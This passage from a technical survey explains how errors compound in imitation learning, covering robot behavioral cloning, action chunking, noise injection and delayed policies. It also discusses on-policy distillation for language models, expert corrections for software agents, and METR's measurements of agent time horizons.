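| System 1 | x: 1.2x + 0.3y; y: −0.3x + 0.6y | x: 0; y: 0.6y |
| System 2 | x: −0.95x + 0.3y; y: 0.6y | x: 0; y: 0.6y |

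Both systems are stable without any control. In system 1, x would grow by 20 percent per step on its own, but a positive x lowers y, which then lowers x.

In these demonstrations x is always 0. Both experts add −0.3y to x, which cancels the effect of y, so the recordings look the same for both systems. A learner that copies this also cancels the effect of y that kept system 1 stable. Within each system, x then depends only on how the learner responds to x. If it adds ax, x becomes (1.2 + a)x in system 1 and (−0.95 + a)x in system 2.

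No single value of a stops errors from growing in both systems. Setting a to −1.2, as the first expert does, removes any error immediately in system 1 but more than doubles it at each step in system 2. With the best compromise, −0.125, x still grows by 7.5 percent a step in both systems, or about 1,400-fold in 100 steps.

The learner could avoid this by doing nothing, since both systems are stable without control. But it would then differ greatly from the expert on the demonstrated states, so its error would be large from the start.

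The first small error in x comes from another part of the task. Half of the runs start in a region where the expert's action follows an irregular curve that the learner can only approximate, and the learner's mistake there makes x nonzero at the next step. The full proof extends the argument from linear policies to all smooth ones, because any smooth policy is nearly linear close to zero.

If the learner knew the dynamics, it could restrict itself to policies that keep the true system stable. The search might be slow, but the learner's errors would not compound.

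### Policies that escape the bound

The theorem does not cover policies that remember earlier states, respond abruptly to small changes, or randomise differently in different states. Simchowitz and colleagues illustrate these exceptions with a one-number system whose sign is unknown. With a growth factor of 1.5, the state x becomes either 1.5x + u or −1.5x + u, where u is the learner's action. Any smooth deterministic policy lets errors grow in at least one of the two cases. These policies do not:

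- A policy with memory can try one action, see how x responds, and work out the sign. Even a policy that just alternates between u = −1.5x and u = 1.5x removes the error within two steps, after tripling it at worst.
- A policy that picks one of those two actions at random removes the error with probability ½ at each step and otherwise triples it. After ten steps the error has survived in only one run in 1,024, though there it is about 59,000 times its original size. Because costs have a cap, such rare large errors do limited harm.
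- An abrupt policy can switch between the two actions depending on the size of x. If one action makes the error grow, x soon reaches a size at which the policy uses the other.

A simulation tested ordinary learning methods on a four-dimensional version of system 1. Each learner trained on 8,192 demonstrations and ran for up to 32 steps from 80 starting states. As standard behavioral cloning trained, its error on held-out demonstrations fell, but its error when run rose. Random actions did worse than the learned policies at first but better by the end, because their errors did not accumulate.

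Diffusion policies, which generate an action by gradually removing noise from a random starting point, did better than standard cloning. They did better still when they predicted four or eight actions at once and executed them all before observing the state again. With this method, called action chunking, the error did not grow exponentially. The task was designed to be difficult, so the simulation confirms that exponential growth can happen but not that it is common in robotics.

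### A guarantee for action chunking

Action chunking was already standard in robot learning when Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2026) proved, in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, that it can prevent exponential error growth in open-loop stable systems. With long enough chunks, the total squared error when the policy runs is at most a constant times the total squared error on the expert's data, and the constant does not depend on the horizon.

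During a chunk, the learner does not react to its own deviation, so the system's stability shrinks it. When the chunk ends, the learner observes the state again, and its response may enlarge the remaining deviation. Suppose a deviation shrinks by 10 percent per step and a bad response can multiply it by four. After 14 steps, 23 percent of the deviation is left, and four times that is 92 percent of the original, so errors shrink from one chunk to the next. With 13 steps, they could grow. The required chunk length increases only with the logarithm of the multiplier, so moderately long chunks are enough.

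The learner has to execute the predicted actions without observing the state between them. If it predicts 14 actions but executes only the first before predicting again, the lower bound still applies. The proof also assumes that the learned policy would be stable in some imagined system, though not necessarily the real one. Zhang and colleagues do not enforce this condition and leave open how best to ensure it.

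The benefit of action chunking depends on open-loop stability. Robot arms are often open-loop stable because a low-level controller pulls the hand towards the position the policy outputs. In Tool Hang, a simulated task in which a robot arm assembles a frame and hangs a tool on it, executing slightly longer chunks greatly increased the success of a policy trained on 100 demonstrations. The policy received the full state, so missing information cannot explain the gain. In HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner that is not open-loop stable, chunking severely hurt performance.

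### Unstable systems and wider data

Simchowitz and colleagues prove that if the system is unstable without control, the worst-case performance gap for any policy can reach the order of 2ᵀ × Tε, up to a constant cap, even if the policy has memory, randomises, or responds abruptly. Ignoring constants, a total error of one in a million reaches the cap after about 20 steps. The expert in these tasks keeps the system stable, so the demonstrations look safe. The proof requires a state made up of many numbers, at least 43 for a run of 100 steps.

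The remaining option is to change the demonstrations. In the example with two systems, they contain only states where x is 0, so they don't show how the expert would correct an error in x. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that plain behavioral cloning works if the expert's states are well spread, meaning roughly that they vary smoothly in every direction. A smooth policy that is accurate on such data must also be accurate nearby. When the policy is run, its total error is then at most order T times its total error on the expert's data, even in a system that is unstable without control.

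One way to spread the data is to disturb the expert. Laskey, Lee and colleagues (2017), in *DART*, introduced a method that adds random noise to a supervisor's actions during demonstrations, so that the supervisor has to show how to recover:

1. The supervisor gives some demonstrations, and the learner trains a policy on them.
2. The learner measures how the policy's actions differ from the supervisor's. It then sets noise with a similar pattern, scaled to the error it expects from the final policy.
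3. The supervisor gives more demonstrations with this noise, and the learner retrains on all the data.

Pomerleau rejected deliberate swerves in the early 1990s because the network would learn to swerve too. DART avoids this problem by training on the action the supervisor intended instead of the disturbed action the robot carried out.

The 2017 theorem compares the distance between the learner's runs and the supervisor's with and without noise. This distance is infinite whenever the learner departs from a deterministic supervisor, and adding any amount of Gaussian noise makes it finite. The theorem therefore shows that noise reduces the distance, but not by how much.

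The experiments are stronger evidence. On four simulated locomotion tasks, DART performed as well as DAgger. On the hardest, a humanoid, it used a third of DAgger's computing time. During data collection, the noise reduced the supervisor's reward by only 5 percent, while the policies DAgger ran earned over 80 percent less than the supervisor.

Four supervisors also taught a real robot to push objects aside and reach a mustard bottle. Each gave ten ordinary demonstrations and then 30 more with each method. DART succeeded in 79 percent of tests and behavioral cloning in 49 percent. Doubling the noise lowered DART's success to 72 percent, perhaps because the supervisors found the robot too hard to control.

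### How much noise, and where

Zhang and colleagues found a simpler method in which the expert provides all the demonstrations before training begins. Half are ordinary, and half have noise of a fixed size σ, equally strong in every direction. If the expert keeps a smooth system stable, the learned policy's total squared error in use is at most of order T/σ² times its total squared error on these demonstrations. Under a further condition on how errors are distributed, the factor T disappears once there is enough data.

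Random noise works because it enters the system in the same way as the learner's mistakes. The noise pushes the state furthest in the directions where mistakes grow fastest, so the demonstrations contain the most corrections there. The learner's mistakes can also hardly push the state in directions that the noise barely reaches.

In theory, the ordinary runs matter because noise in a curved system shifts the average path. Noisy runs alone may never include the path the learner should follow, which can leave an error that more data will not remove. On HalfCheetah, the exact mix of ordinary and noisy runs hardly affected performance once there were enough noisy ones. Recording the intended actions mattered much more. With strong noise, training on the disturbed actions was catastrophic, while training on the intended ones improved the policy.

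Laskey and colleagues found that unadjusted noise, which is equal in every direction, performed poorly and produced unsafe policies, but Zhang and colleagues found that it matched more elaborate methods on HalfCheetah and was more reliable than DAgger or DART on a humanoid. The amount of noise may explain the difference. Laskey's 2017 experiments used a standard deviation of 1 for every control, while the strong noise in the HalfCheetah test changed each control by about 0.4. Zhang and colleagues also caution that random disturbances may be undesirable for very dexterous robots.

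### Delayed observations and chunking

The theorem on chunking gives one reason why the method could work, but its success on real robots may have other causes. Engineers have suggested that chunks keep movements consistent, or that they help by reducing the number of decisions the policy makes per run. Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, tested these explanations with delayed policies, which make a new decision at every step but base it on what the robot observed k steps earlier.

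The older observation can help because the robot had made fewer mistakes by then, so its state was closer to the demonstrations. Lazzati and colleagues consider systems in which an error need not shrink. A policy that uses the current state can multiply its per-step error by about 2ᵀ. For both chunked and delayed policies, the limit is of order

(k + 1)^(T/k)

times the per-step error, if they can predict the expert's actions k steps ahead equally well. For 100 steps, 2ᵀ is about 10³⁰, while the limit is about 26 billion with k = 10 and 2,600 with k = 50. With a fixed k the growth is still exponential. The constant limit of Zhang and colleagues requires a system in which errors shrink.

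The table gives success rates in percent on Libero-90, a set of 90 simulated tasks with 50 human demonstrations each, and on four tasks from the Robomimic benchmark. Results for chunks and fixed delays use the best length for each benchmark.

| Task | Current observation | Chunks | Fixed delay | Random delays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Libero-90 | 68.9 | 89.2 | 94.0 | 93.6 |
| Can | 83.7 | 97.2 | 93.5 | 96.7 |
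| Square | 69.0 | 85.4 | 80.8 | 82.4 |
| Transport | 3.3 | 12.6 | 7.9 | 12.1 |
| Tool Hang | 28.0 | 75.2 | 51.6 | 71.8 |

On Libero-90, a fixed delay did better than chunking, so chunking's success cannot depend on making fewer decisions. On Robomimic, a fixed delay gave only part of chunking's benefit. Lazzati and colleagues attribute the rest to an averaging effect, because a chunked policy learns to predict each action from observations of many ages. Choosing a random delay at each step uses all these predictions, and it came close to chunking on every task. On three real robot-arm tasks, random delays matched or exceeded chunking, while a fixed delay generally fell short.

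Delay also helps for a reason unrelated to compounding. A person opening a drawer may pause for several steps after touching the handle. The current image alone does not show how long the policy has waited, but an image from before the pause can show when to move. Equal success rates therefore do not prove that delay and chunking reduce compounding equally, although the theorem shows that they have the same worst-case limit. These results came from policies making 15 to 20 decisions per second. At 50 to 60 per second, delay alone could not replace chunking.

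### Measuring stability directly

Goyal (2026), in *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking*, tested whether errors grow or shrink in 12 simulated manipulation tasks. At each of many states, the simulator disturbed one action by about as much as the policy's usual error, replayed the following actions unchanged, and measured the distance from an undisturbed run. A state counted as stable if a trend fitted to the distance at least halved over the measurement window, and as unstable if it at least doubled. In both cases, the trend had to be statistically clear. The table shows the results for states from demonstrations of four of the tasks.

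| Task | Stable, 24 steps | Unstable, 24 steps | Stable, 8 steps | Unstable, 8 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lift | 0.0% | 21.1% | 0.0% | 69.7% |
| Tool Hang | 1.4% | 31.3% | 1.2% | 65.6% |
| Coffee | 5.5% | 18.4% | 5.2% | 42.0% |
| Open Cabinet | 1.2% | 3.2% | 2.3% | 74.4% |

Across all 12 tasks, at most 5.5 percent of states were stable over 24 steps, and most were neither stable nor unstable. An error typically grew during the first few steps and then levelled off, which is why far more states were unstable over the shorter window.

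These results cast doubt on the idea that errors in robot tasks shrink quickly during a chunk, but they do not refute the theorem. Its definition of stability permits some early growth in error, and an error that declined slowly over 24 steps would not count as stable in these measurements. A gripper that stayed a centimetre to one side would also fall between stable and unstable. Each test also introduced only one error, so it could not show how errors from successive chunks add up.

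Goyal repeated the test with the policy choosing a new action at every step, but errors still rarely shrank. Each task had between 3 and 88 clearly stable states and hundreds that were not. In states where an error grew during a chunk, choosing a new action at every step almost never led the policy to correct it. Goyal suggests training policies on disturbed states, as DART does, instead of expecting them to learn recovery from ordinary demonstrations.

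### Corrections, memory and the amount of data

If chunking helps mainly by limiting compounding errors, teaching a policy to recover should make long chunks less useful. Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues tested this in *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026), using a simulated task of screwing a leg into a table. One of their two scripted experts acted only on the latest two images, which were all the policy could see. The other also relied on memory, for example to pause for a set number of steps or repeat an alignment.

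After 200 demonstrations from each expert, the policies went through three rounds of HG-DAgger, in which the expert takes over from a failing policy. Each round added 40 corrections. Separate policies executed 1, 3, 6, 10 or 15 actions between observations. The corrections only slightly reduced the best number of actions for the expert without memory and did not noticeably change it for the expert with memory. They fixed failures such as missed insertions, but the robot still sometimes aligned the leg repeatedly without inserting it.

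Changing the expert had a much larger effect. Policies trained on demonstrations from the expert without memory did best when they took a new observation at every step, and three other simulated tasks gave the same result. Policies trained on demonstrations from people or from the expert with memory did best when they executed longer runs of actions between observations. Zeng and colleagues conclude that these long runs mainly compensate for the policy seeing too little of the past.

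This seems to contradict Zhang and colleagues, who found large gains from chunking in Tool Hang with an expert that had no memory. The amount of data may explain part of the disagreement. With 100 demonstrations, the best chunk length in the table-leg task was four actions even for the expert without memory, but that preference disappeared with 200 or more. Zhang and colleagues used 50 or 100, and their expert succeeded only about 70 percent of the time. Zeng and colleagues suggest that keeping only the successful runs could have made that expert's behaviour appear to depend on the past.

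Lazzati and colleagues used 50 demonstrations per task and found little relation between how much an expert's actions depended on the past and how much chunking helped. This is also consistent with compounding errors mattering more when data are scarce, though the tasks and methods differ too much to be sure.

Giving the policy more images also tests the memory explanation. Trained on 1,000 demonstrations from the expert with memory, policies that saw 12 to 20 images and executed fewer than four actions at a time reached 93.2 percent success. The best policy with two images executed six actions at a time and reached 90.6 percent.

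On a real robot, the best policy with two images executed eight actions at a time, while the best policy with eight images executed two actions at a time. The eight-image policy had a higher success rate at tipping a single pill out of a bottle (90 percent, up from 75) and at sliding a paper slip into a small bag (85 percent, up from 80). Each figure comes from only 20 trials, so the differences in success could be due to chance.

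## Language models that continue their own text

A language model writes by choosing one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Tokens come from a finite list, so a learner can match the expert's choice exactly, which it could rarely do with steering angles. In 2015, the standard way to train such a model was behavioral cloning on reference text, and researchers were beginning to ask whether its mistakes would compound when it wrote by itself.

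In the terms of the earlier theorems, the state is all the text so far, including the prompt, and the action is the next token. The horizon T is the number of tokens in the response. The expert is the person or stronger model that wrote the training text. During training, the learner predicts each token from the expert's preceding text, but when it generates a response, it continues text that it partly wrote itself.

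A language model adds each token it chooses to the end of the text. A wrong token therefore stays in the state permanently, but the model can still write a correction after it. Many continuations can be equally good, so a token that differs from the reference is not necessarily a mistake.

### Exposure bias and scheduled sampling

In 2015, Marc'Aurelio Ranzato and colleagues named this problem exposure bias, because training exposes the model only to reference text. It is the same problem as self-induced distribution shift in imitation learning.

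In the same year, Samy Bengio and colleagues proposed a remedy called scheduled sampling. Before each prediction in training, the method randomly chooses whether the previous token comes from the reference text or from the model. The probability of using the model's token rises as training goes on.

Scheduled sampling still takes the correct next word from the reference text. Suppose the reference is "She lives in New York" and the model replaces "New" with "Los". Scheduled sampling then trains the model to write "York" next, whereas a live expert, as in DAgger, would supply "Angeles". A stronger language model can act as that expert and label every token of every draft, which would be impractical for people.

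### On-policy distillation

Distillation trains one model, the student, to imitate another, the teacher, which is usually larger. In the ordinary version, the teacher writes responses and the student clones them. On-policy distillation trains on the student's own responses:

1. The student receives a prompt and writes a complete response.
2. For each token in the response, the teacher computes the probability that it would have given that token after the same preceding text.
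3. Each token gets a score, which is ln(teacher's probability / student's probability).
4. An update to the student's weights makes tokens with positive scores more likely and tokens with negative scores less likely, in proportion to the size of the score.
5. The updated student writes new responses, and the process repeats.

Suppose the student has written "7 × 8 =" and gives "54" a probability of 0.4 and "56" a probability of 0.3, while the teacher gives them 0.01 and 0.95. The score is ln(0.01/0.4), or −3.7, if the student writes "54", and +1.2 if it writes "56". Averaged over the tokens the student might write, the score is minus the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two models' predictions, so it reaches its maximum of zero only when the predictions are identical.

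Like DAgger, the method runs the learner to collect states and gets expert feedback on each one. But DAgger's expert supplies the right action, while the teacher only scores the token that the student generated. If the student never generates "56", the scores don't directly show that the teacher gives it a higher probability. Some versions remove this limit by comparing the two models' probabilities for every possible token.

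DAgger retrains on the data from every round, but on-policy distillation replaces old responses with new ones, so the earlier no-regret argument does not directly apply to it.

The two methods share a simplification. *On the Position Bias of On-Policy Distillation* (2026) explains that the usual update treats the preceding text as fixed. The update therefore does not penalize a token for the errors it causes later. Similarly, DAgger counts a slightly late turn and a drive off a cliff as equal errors.

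### A comparison with fixed text

In *Train Where the Quantized Model Goes*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of training on quantized models. Quantization saves memory by storing a model's weights with fewer bits, but the rounding slightly changes the model's prediction at every token. The researchers quantized several models to fewer than three bits per weight, then trained each one to match a full-precision teacher on fixed text.

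The table shows how much of the original models' scores remained after this first stage, averaged over six compressed versions of Qwen3 models. Lengths are the original models' average response lengths.

| Task | Response length | Score retained |
|---|---|---|
| Nine short-answer benchmarks | None, as the model only rates given answers | 86% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | About 130 tokens | 56% |
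| MBPP (short programs) | About 130 tokens | 59% |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | About 410 tokens | 27% |
| AMC23 (competition mathematics) | About 3,200 tokens | 16% |

Compounding errors would produce this pattern, but the mathematics problems with longer answers are also harder, which could also explain it. How the responses failed is better evidence of compounding errors. On 200 MATH-500 problems, 70 percent of the smallest model's responses ended in repeated phrases from which the model did not recover, compared with 12 percent for the original. The two models finished responses at similar rates over the first few dozen tokens, and then the rates diverged.

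A second stage of on-policy distillation cut the looping to 17 percent and raised accuracy from 10.4 to 24.2 percent, close to the original's 27.2 percent. But more than half of the responses still hit the length limit, about twice the original's share. Across four models at two levels of compression, average retention rose from 35 to 70 percent on MATH-500 and from 66 to 91 percent on HumanEval, a programming test.

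More training on fixed text, with the same number of updates, improved reasoning much less than the second stage did. But the second stage also rewarded correct answers and working programs, so the comparison cannot isolate the benefit of training on the student's own text. Some scores also fell, with one version of Falcon3-1B dropping from 5.0 to 2.5 percent on AMC23 and from 24.6 to 24.1 percent on MBPP.

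### When the teacher inherits mistakes

On-policy distillation assumes that the teacher can still provide useful guidance after the student has gone wrong. *On the Position Bias of On-Policy Distillation* tests this by having a 4-billion-parameter teacher finish answers that a 0.6-billion-parameter student started. As the student's part grew longer, the teacher's accuracy fell rapidly towards the student's.

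This measures fairly directly how earlier text affects later success, because the teacher stayed the same and only the length of the student's opening changed. A longer opening left the teacher less of the answer to write, but a teacher that reliably corrected mistakes would have lost little accuracy. The result therefore suggests that many of the student's mistakes were hard to recover from, even for a better model.

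The position of a token also affected how much the student learned from it. Training on only the first 30 percent of each response worked at least as well as training on all of it, while training on the last 30 percent helped very little. The teacher's scores may be less reliable late in a response, or early tokens may matter more because they determine the approach to the problem.

The proposed remedy gives a token less weight the more the student and teacher have disagreed on earlier tokens. With a 4-billion-parameter student and a 30-billion-parameter teacher, accuracy on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, was 49.3 percent after ten updates with the weighting and 42.4 percent without it. By the end of training, the gap had narrowed to 49.7 percent versus 48.0 percent, so the weighting mainly made learning faster.

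Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Backtracking When It Strays*, call the teacher's difficulty reversed exposure bias. They found that as the text grew longer, the teacher's predictions after student text moved further from its predictions after its own text. The teacher also gave the student's tokens lower probabilities than the student did, from which they concluded that the teacher mostly discourages the student without offering positive guidance. The lower probabilities are weak evidence for that conclusion, because tokens drawn from a student's distribution have, on average, a higher log probability under that distribution than under any other. Such a gap would appear even with a perfect teacher.

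The method lets the student write until the teacher assigns too low a probability to a step, with a looser threshold where the teacher is uncertain. The teacher then continues from just before the step where its rating dropped most sharply. The training text keeps the student's faulty steps and adds the teacher's correction after them, so it includes an example of recovery. This improved average performance on reasoning tasks by about 3 percent.

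### Expert corrections for agents

An agent is a language model that works over many turns, calling tools whose output becomes part of the state. If an agent looks for a bug in the wrong file, what it reads there influences its next decision.

In *Training Robust Multi-Turn LM Agents with On-Policy Expert Corrections*, Lauffer measured this drift in agents that fix software bugs. A separate model converted each partial run into a list of numbers, and Lauffer compared the distributions of these lists for the student and the expert at every turn. The distance between the two distributions grew steadily, even though the student had trained on the expert's runs. Separate samples of expert runs stayed close together. The drift was very similar for students with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters.

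Asking the expert for one action at a time, as DAgger does, is expensive for such agents because the expert has to process the history again at every turn. It also yields no complete expert run that one could test. Lauffer's team switches models once per run instead:

1. The student starts the task.
2. Partway through, at a random turn or when the student gets off track, the expert takes over with the student's full history and finishes the task.
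3. The team discards the run if the final program fails its tests.
4. The student trains only on the expert's part of the remaining runs.

This resembles the human-gated corrections for robots, except that the expert never returns control. Unlike on-policy distillation, the method does not require token probabilities, so it also works with commercial models that do not reveal them.

On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bugs in public software, corrections beat cloning with both sizes of student, and a mixture of corrections and full expert runs worked best. With corrections added to its training, the larger student fixed a share of the bugs several percentage points higher than strong cloned models did.

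Training the larger student on its own complete runs made it worse, even though every run in the data had passed its tests. Successful runs can contain bad habits, such as repeating an action or opening files needlessly, and training reinforces them. Lauffer found that simple filters to remove such behaviour were essential. The states the student reached were useful for training even though the actions it took there often were not.

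In conversation, the other party's replies also shape the state. *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a mathematics tutor that makes a small error. A real pupil may object or become confused, but a model trained only on recordings of good lessons has not practised responding to this. Practising with a simulated user exposes the model to such states, but the simulated user may not behave like a real one.

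Both kinds of mismatch have a proven quadratic bound. If simulated replies differ from real ones by δ per turn, performance in practice differs from performance in simulation by at most order T²δ. In the experiments, ordinary simulated users often accepted wrong answers or gave away the right ones. Training with simulated users worked better than training on fixed conversations, and results improved further when the simulated users were first trained on real conversations.

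### The (1 − e)ⁿ argument

In talks in 2023, Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, used a short calculation to argue that models that write token by token cannot be reliable over long answers. Suppose each token has a probability e of taking the text outside the set of correct answers. An answer of n tokens is then correct with probability

(1 − e)ⁿ,

where n is the length that the earlier bounds call T. With e = 0.001, this is 37 percent for 1,000 tokens and 0.005 percent for 10,000.

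The same formula gives the chance that the car in the earlier example is still in its lane, if it never returns after leaving. For text, the formula assumes that every token is equally likely to cause the first error, however much correct text precedes it, and that later text can't repair an error.

The first assumption fails when some questions are harder than others. Suppose a model never errs on half of its questions and errs on 1 percent of tokens on the other half. The average error rate at the start is 0.5 percent, so the formula predicts that fewer than 1 percent of 1,000-token answers are correct. The true share is 50 percent, because all the errors fall on the hard questions.

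Repairs can change the result even more. If e is still 0.001 but the model has a 1 percent chance of repairing an error at each later token, the chance that an uncorrected error remains levels off at 0.001/(0.001 + 0.01), or about 9 percent. At 10,000 tokens, about 91 percent of answers are correct, compared with 0.005 percent without repairs.

Training can also lower e as answers get longer. When the expert is deterministic, the guarantee of Foster and colleagues limits the chance that the policy disagrees with the expert at any point in a run. In their test on text, however, the gap between the policy and the expert grew with length.

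However, the looping models and the teachers given poor openings suggest that weak models make many mistakes that later text does not repair. The formula correctly describes what would happen if later text repaired no mistakes, but the actual rate of decline has to be measured.

### Agent success on longer tasks

The best-known measurements come from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's 50 percent time horizon as the length of task the agent is expected to complete half the time, where length is the time a human expert needs for the task. These data therefore test a version of the argument in which errors occur per minute of human work instead of per token.

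In August 2025, METR added OpenAI's GPT-5 to its results, with a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. By March 2026 the longest horizon was about 12 hours, for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, according to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026). In May, METR warned that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that capabilities relevant to AI research were improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. Even if the formula were exactly right, a fivefold longer horizon would only require an error rate e one fifth as high, and the formula places no limit on how far e can fall.

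Ord (2025) proposed in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* that agents fail at a constant rate for each minute a human would need to do the task. Doubling the length of a task would then square the success rate, so an agent that completes half of all one-hour tasks would complete a quarter of two-hour tasks. A possible reason, given in Forethought's edition of the essay, is that a task consists of a series of steps, and failing any one of them could end the attempt.

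Ord withdrew this proposal in February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. A new analysis had fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which can be written as

success rate = 2^(−(t/h)ᵏ),

where t is the length of the task and h is the 50 percent horizon. If k is 1, the failure rate is constant, and if k is below 1, it falls as the task goes on. Every agent had a k significantly below 1, usually about 0.6. The value for humans was about 0.37.

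The table shows what these values imply for an agent or person with a given horizon.

| Length of task | Constant failure rate (k = 1) | Agents (k = 0.6) | Humans (k = 0.37) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/100 of the horizon | 99% | 96% | 88% |
| 1/10 of the horizon | 93% | 84% | 74% |
| Equal to the horizon | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Twice the horizon | 25% | 35% | 41% |
| Ten times the horizon | 0.1% | 6% | 20% |

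Agents therefore do better on very long tasks, and worse on short ones, than they would if their failure rate were constant. This pattern can appear when an agent can do some tasks and not others, as in the example of easy and hard questions, so it does not necessarily mean that an agent becomes more reliable as it works.

METR's results for GPT-5 support this explanation. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, the agent always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR usually runs each task six times. If every attempt had an independent 50 percent chance of success, all six would succeed on only 1.6 percent of tasks.

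*Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* offers an explanation that doesn't involve a chain of steps. It treats the length of a task as a difficulty rating, similar to a chess player's Elo rating, and success depends on how the agent's rating compares with the task's. This fits the data about as well as a constant failure rate. METR's standard curve has the same form:

success rate = 1/(1 + (t/h)ᵇ),

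where b sets how steeply success falls with length.

METR compared this curve with alternatives by predicting results on groups of tasks left out of the fitting. Using one value of b for all agents worked best, while the Weibull curve and most other versions of METR's curve did about equally well. The choice of curve makes little difference near the 50 percent horizon but a large difference at high reliability. Ord notes that the task length an agent can complete 99 percent of the time is one-twentieth as long under the Weibull curve as under METR's.

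In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) let difficulty vary more freely with task length, using 228 tasks and 26 AI models. Difficulty hardly changed between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, then rose steadily with the logarithm of length. With a constant failure rate, an agent would face about 15 times as much risk of failure in a 30-minute task as in a 2-minute one. The result also means that progress from 3 to 30 minutes was much easier than from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

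The estimated horizons are sensitive to the method. METR found that Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes failed tasks that should have been very easy. Counting all its attempts at tasks under 15 minutes as successes lowered its estimated horizon from 12 hours to 9, because the fitted curve became steeper.

The human times are uncertain too, because some people fail tasks and some tasks have only estimated times. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47 percent. But the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis.

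## Why live teaching still helps

By the end of 2024, theory gave little reason to prefer a live expert to recorded demonstrations. Foster and colleagues had proved that a live expert cannot in general improve on the horizon-free guarantee for cloning when policies share parameters and the learner can represent a deterministic expert. Practitioners still found that live experts helped. According to *When to Follow the Teacher* (Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues, 2026), on-policy distillation, where a teacher model scores text that the student wrote, often outperforms training on fixed text.

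The theorem assumes that the learner can represent the expert's policy and that the demonstrations contain no mistakes. Real robots and language models often violate both assumptions, and either violation could give a live expert an advantage.

### A robot that sees less than its teacher

A learner may lack its teacher's senses or body. *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* gives the example of a robot that has no sense of touch and so cannot insert a peg into a hole as skilfully as a person who can feel the peg touch the edge.

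Suppose a warehouse robot chooses left or right 100 times in a run. The first choice determines which aisle it enters, and each later choice determines which side it picks an item from. The teacher can see the whole room and always takes the left aisle, where every item is on the right. In the right aisle, every item is on the left. The robot's camera produces the same image everywhere, so its only deterministic policies are "always left" and "always right".

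"Always right" is wrong only at the first step of the teacher's demonstrations. Its ε is 0.01, the lowest that either policy can reach, so cloning selects it. The robot then turns into the right aisle and is wrong at all 100 steps, which equals the upper bound of T²ε. More demonstrations would not help, because the same policy would still have the lowest error on them.

### What a live teacher adds for a limited learner

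A live teacher would give the label "left" to every state in the right aisle. After retraining on these labels and the original demonstrations, DAgger switches to "always left". The robot now takes the left aisle and is wrong at the other 99 steps. Further rounds mostly alternate between the two policies.

Li and Zhang (2022) proved in *On Efficient Online Imitation Learning via Classification* that every method that picks a single available policy in each round fails on some tasks. In their example, each policy disagrees with the expert on at least (T − 1)/T of the states it visits, although one policy agrees with the expert on at least half of all the states collected. The earlier no-regret argument for DAgger does not apply because the disagreement rate is not convex.

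Their remedy is to draw a policy at random at every step, as SMILe does. The loss is then linear in the mixture's probabilities, and no-regret algorithms exist for linear losses. A warehouse robot that tosses a coin at every step makes 50 mistakes on average, half as many as the cloned policy and about the best that any policy without memory can do. If the robot could remember its first turn, it could copy the teacher perfectly.

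The efficient algorithms from 2022 work only for certain sets of policies. *Agnostic Interactive Imitation Learning* (Li and Zhang, 2024) extends the approach to general sets, but the learner must be able to sample states from a distribution that covers everywhere its policies might go. The algorithm trains several policies on the expert's labels, adding different random examples for each. This method and a simpler version that needs no such samples both outperformed DAgger and cloning on simulated control tasks.

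Even with a live teacher, the learner may not find the best policy it can represent. The factor of T that Rohatgi and colleagues found for misspecified cloning also applies to forward training in the worst case. It is unclear how much this matters in practice, because in the example that proves it, the best policy's squared Hellinger distance from the expert is 2⁻ᵀ. For 50 steps, even 50 times that distance is below 10⁻¹³.

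Computation is also a limit when the learner's policy set does not include the expert's policy. *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* cites a 2024 theorem by Zeyu Jia and colleagues about such sets with up to 2ᵀ policies. In the worst case, finding a nearly optimal policy takes about as many queries as there are policies, whether the learner queries the expert or a simulator. For T = 50 steps, that can be about 10¹⁵ queries. The theorem is consistent with DAgger's bound because even the best available policy can have a large error in these tasks.

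### Practice without a live teacher

*Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* also proposes a method for limited learners that needs no live teacher. Like GAIL, it uses demonstrations and practice in the environment. To shorten the search, it starts practice runs from states in the demonstrations instead of always from the beginning.

With unlimited demonstrations, the performance gap is at most cT, plus terms for imperfect training. Here c measures how far the learner's best available improvement falls short of the best possible one, averaged over the expert's states, for whichever current policy and reward make the shortfall largest. If c stays constant as runs get longer, the gap grows at most linearly. But c can be as large as T, and the analysis does not account for whether any policy can recover from a mistake.

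Starting from the expert's states can also waste practice. A humanoid robot might learn to finish a backflip from the halfway point but never be able to reach that point by itself. The paper therefore recommends adding states from a weaker policy that the learner can follow.

In one test, a simulated four-legged robot had to cross a maze in which a barrier blocked the expert's route. Of the methods that trained in the environment, only the one that started from reachable states solved the maze. However, those states came from the best policy the robot could carry out, and engineers would not normally have that policy in advance.

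These results help explain why practice is valuable. A limited learner can't tell from demonstrations which of its unavoidable mistakes are serious, but it can find out by making them. It doesn't need a live teacher for this if it can practise safely, for example in a simulator. A live teacher is more useful when the learner also needs to be shown what to do after a mistake.

### A teacher who makes mistakes

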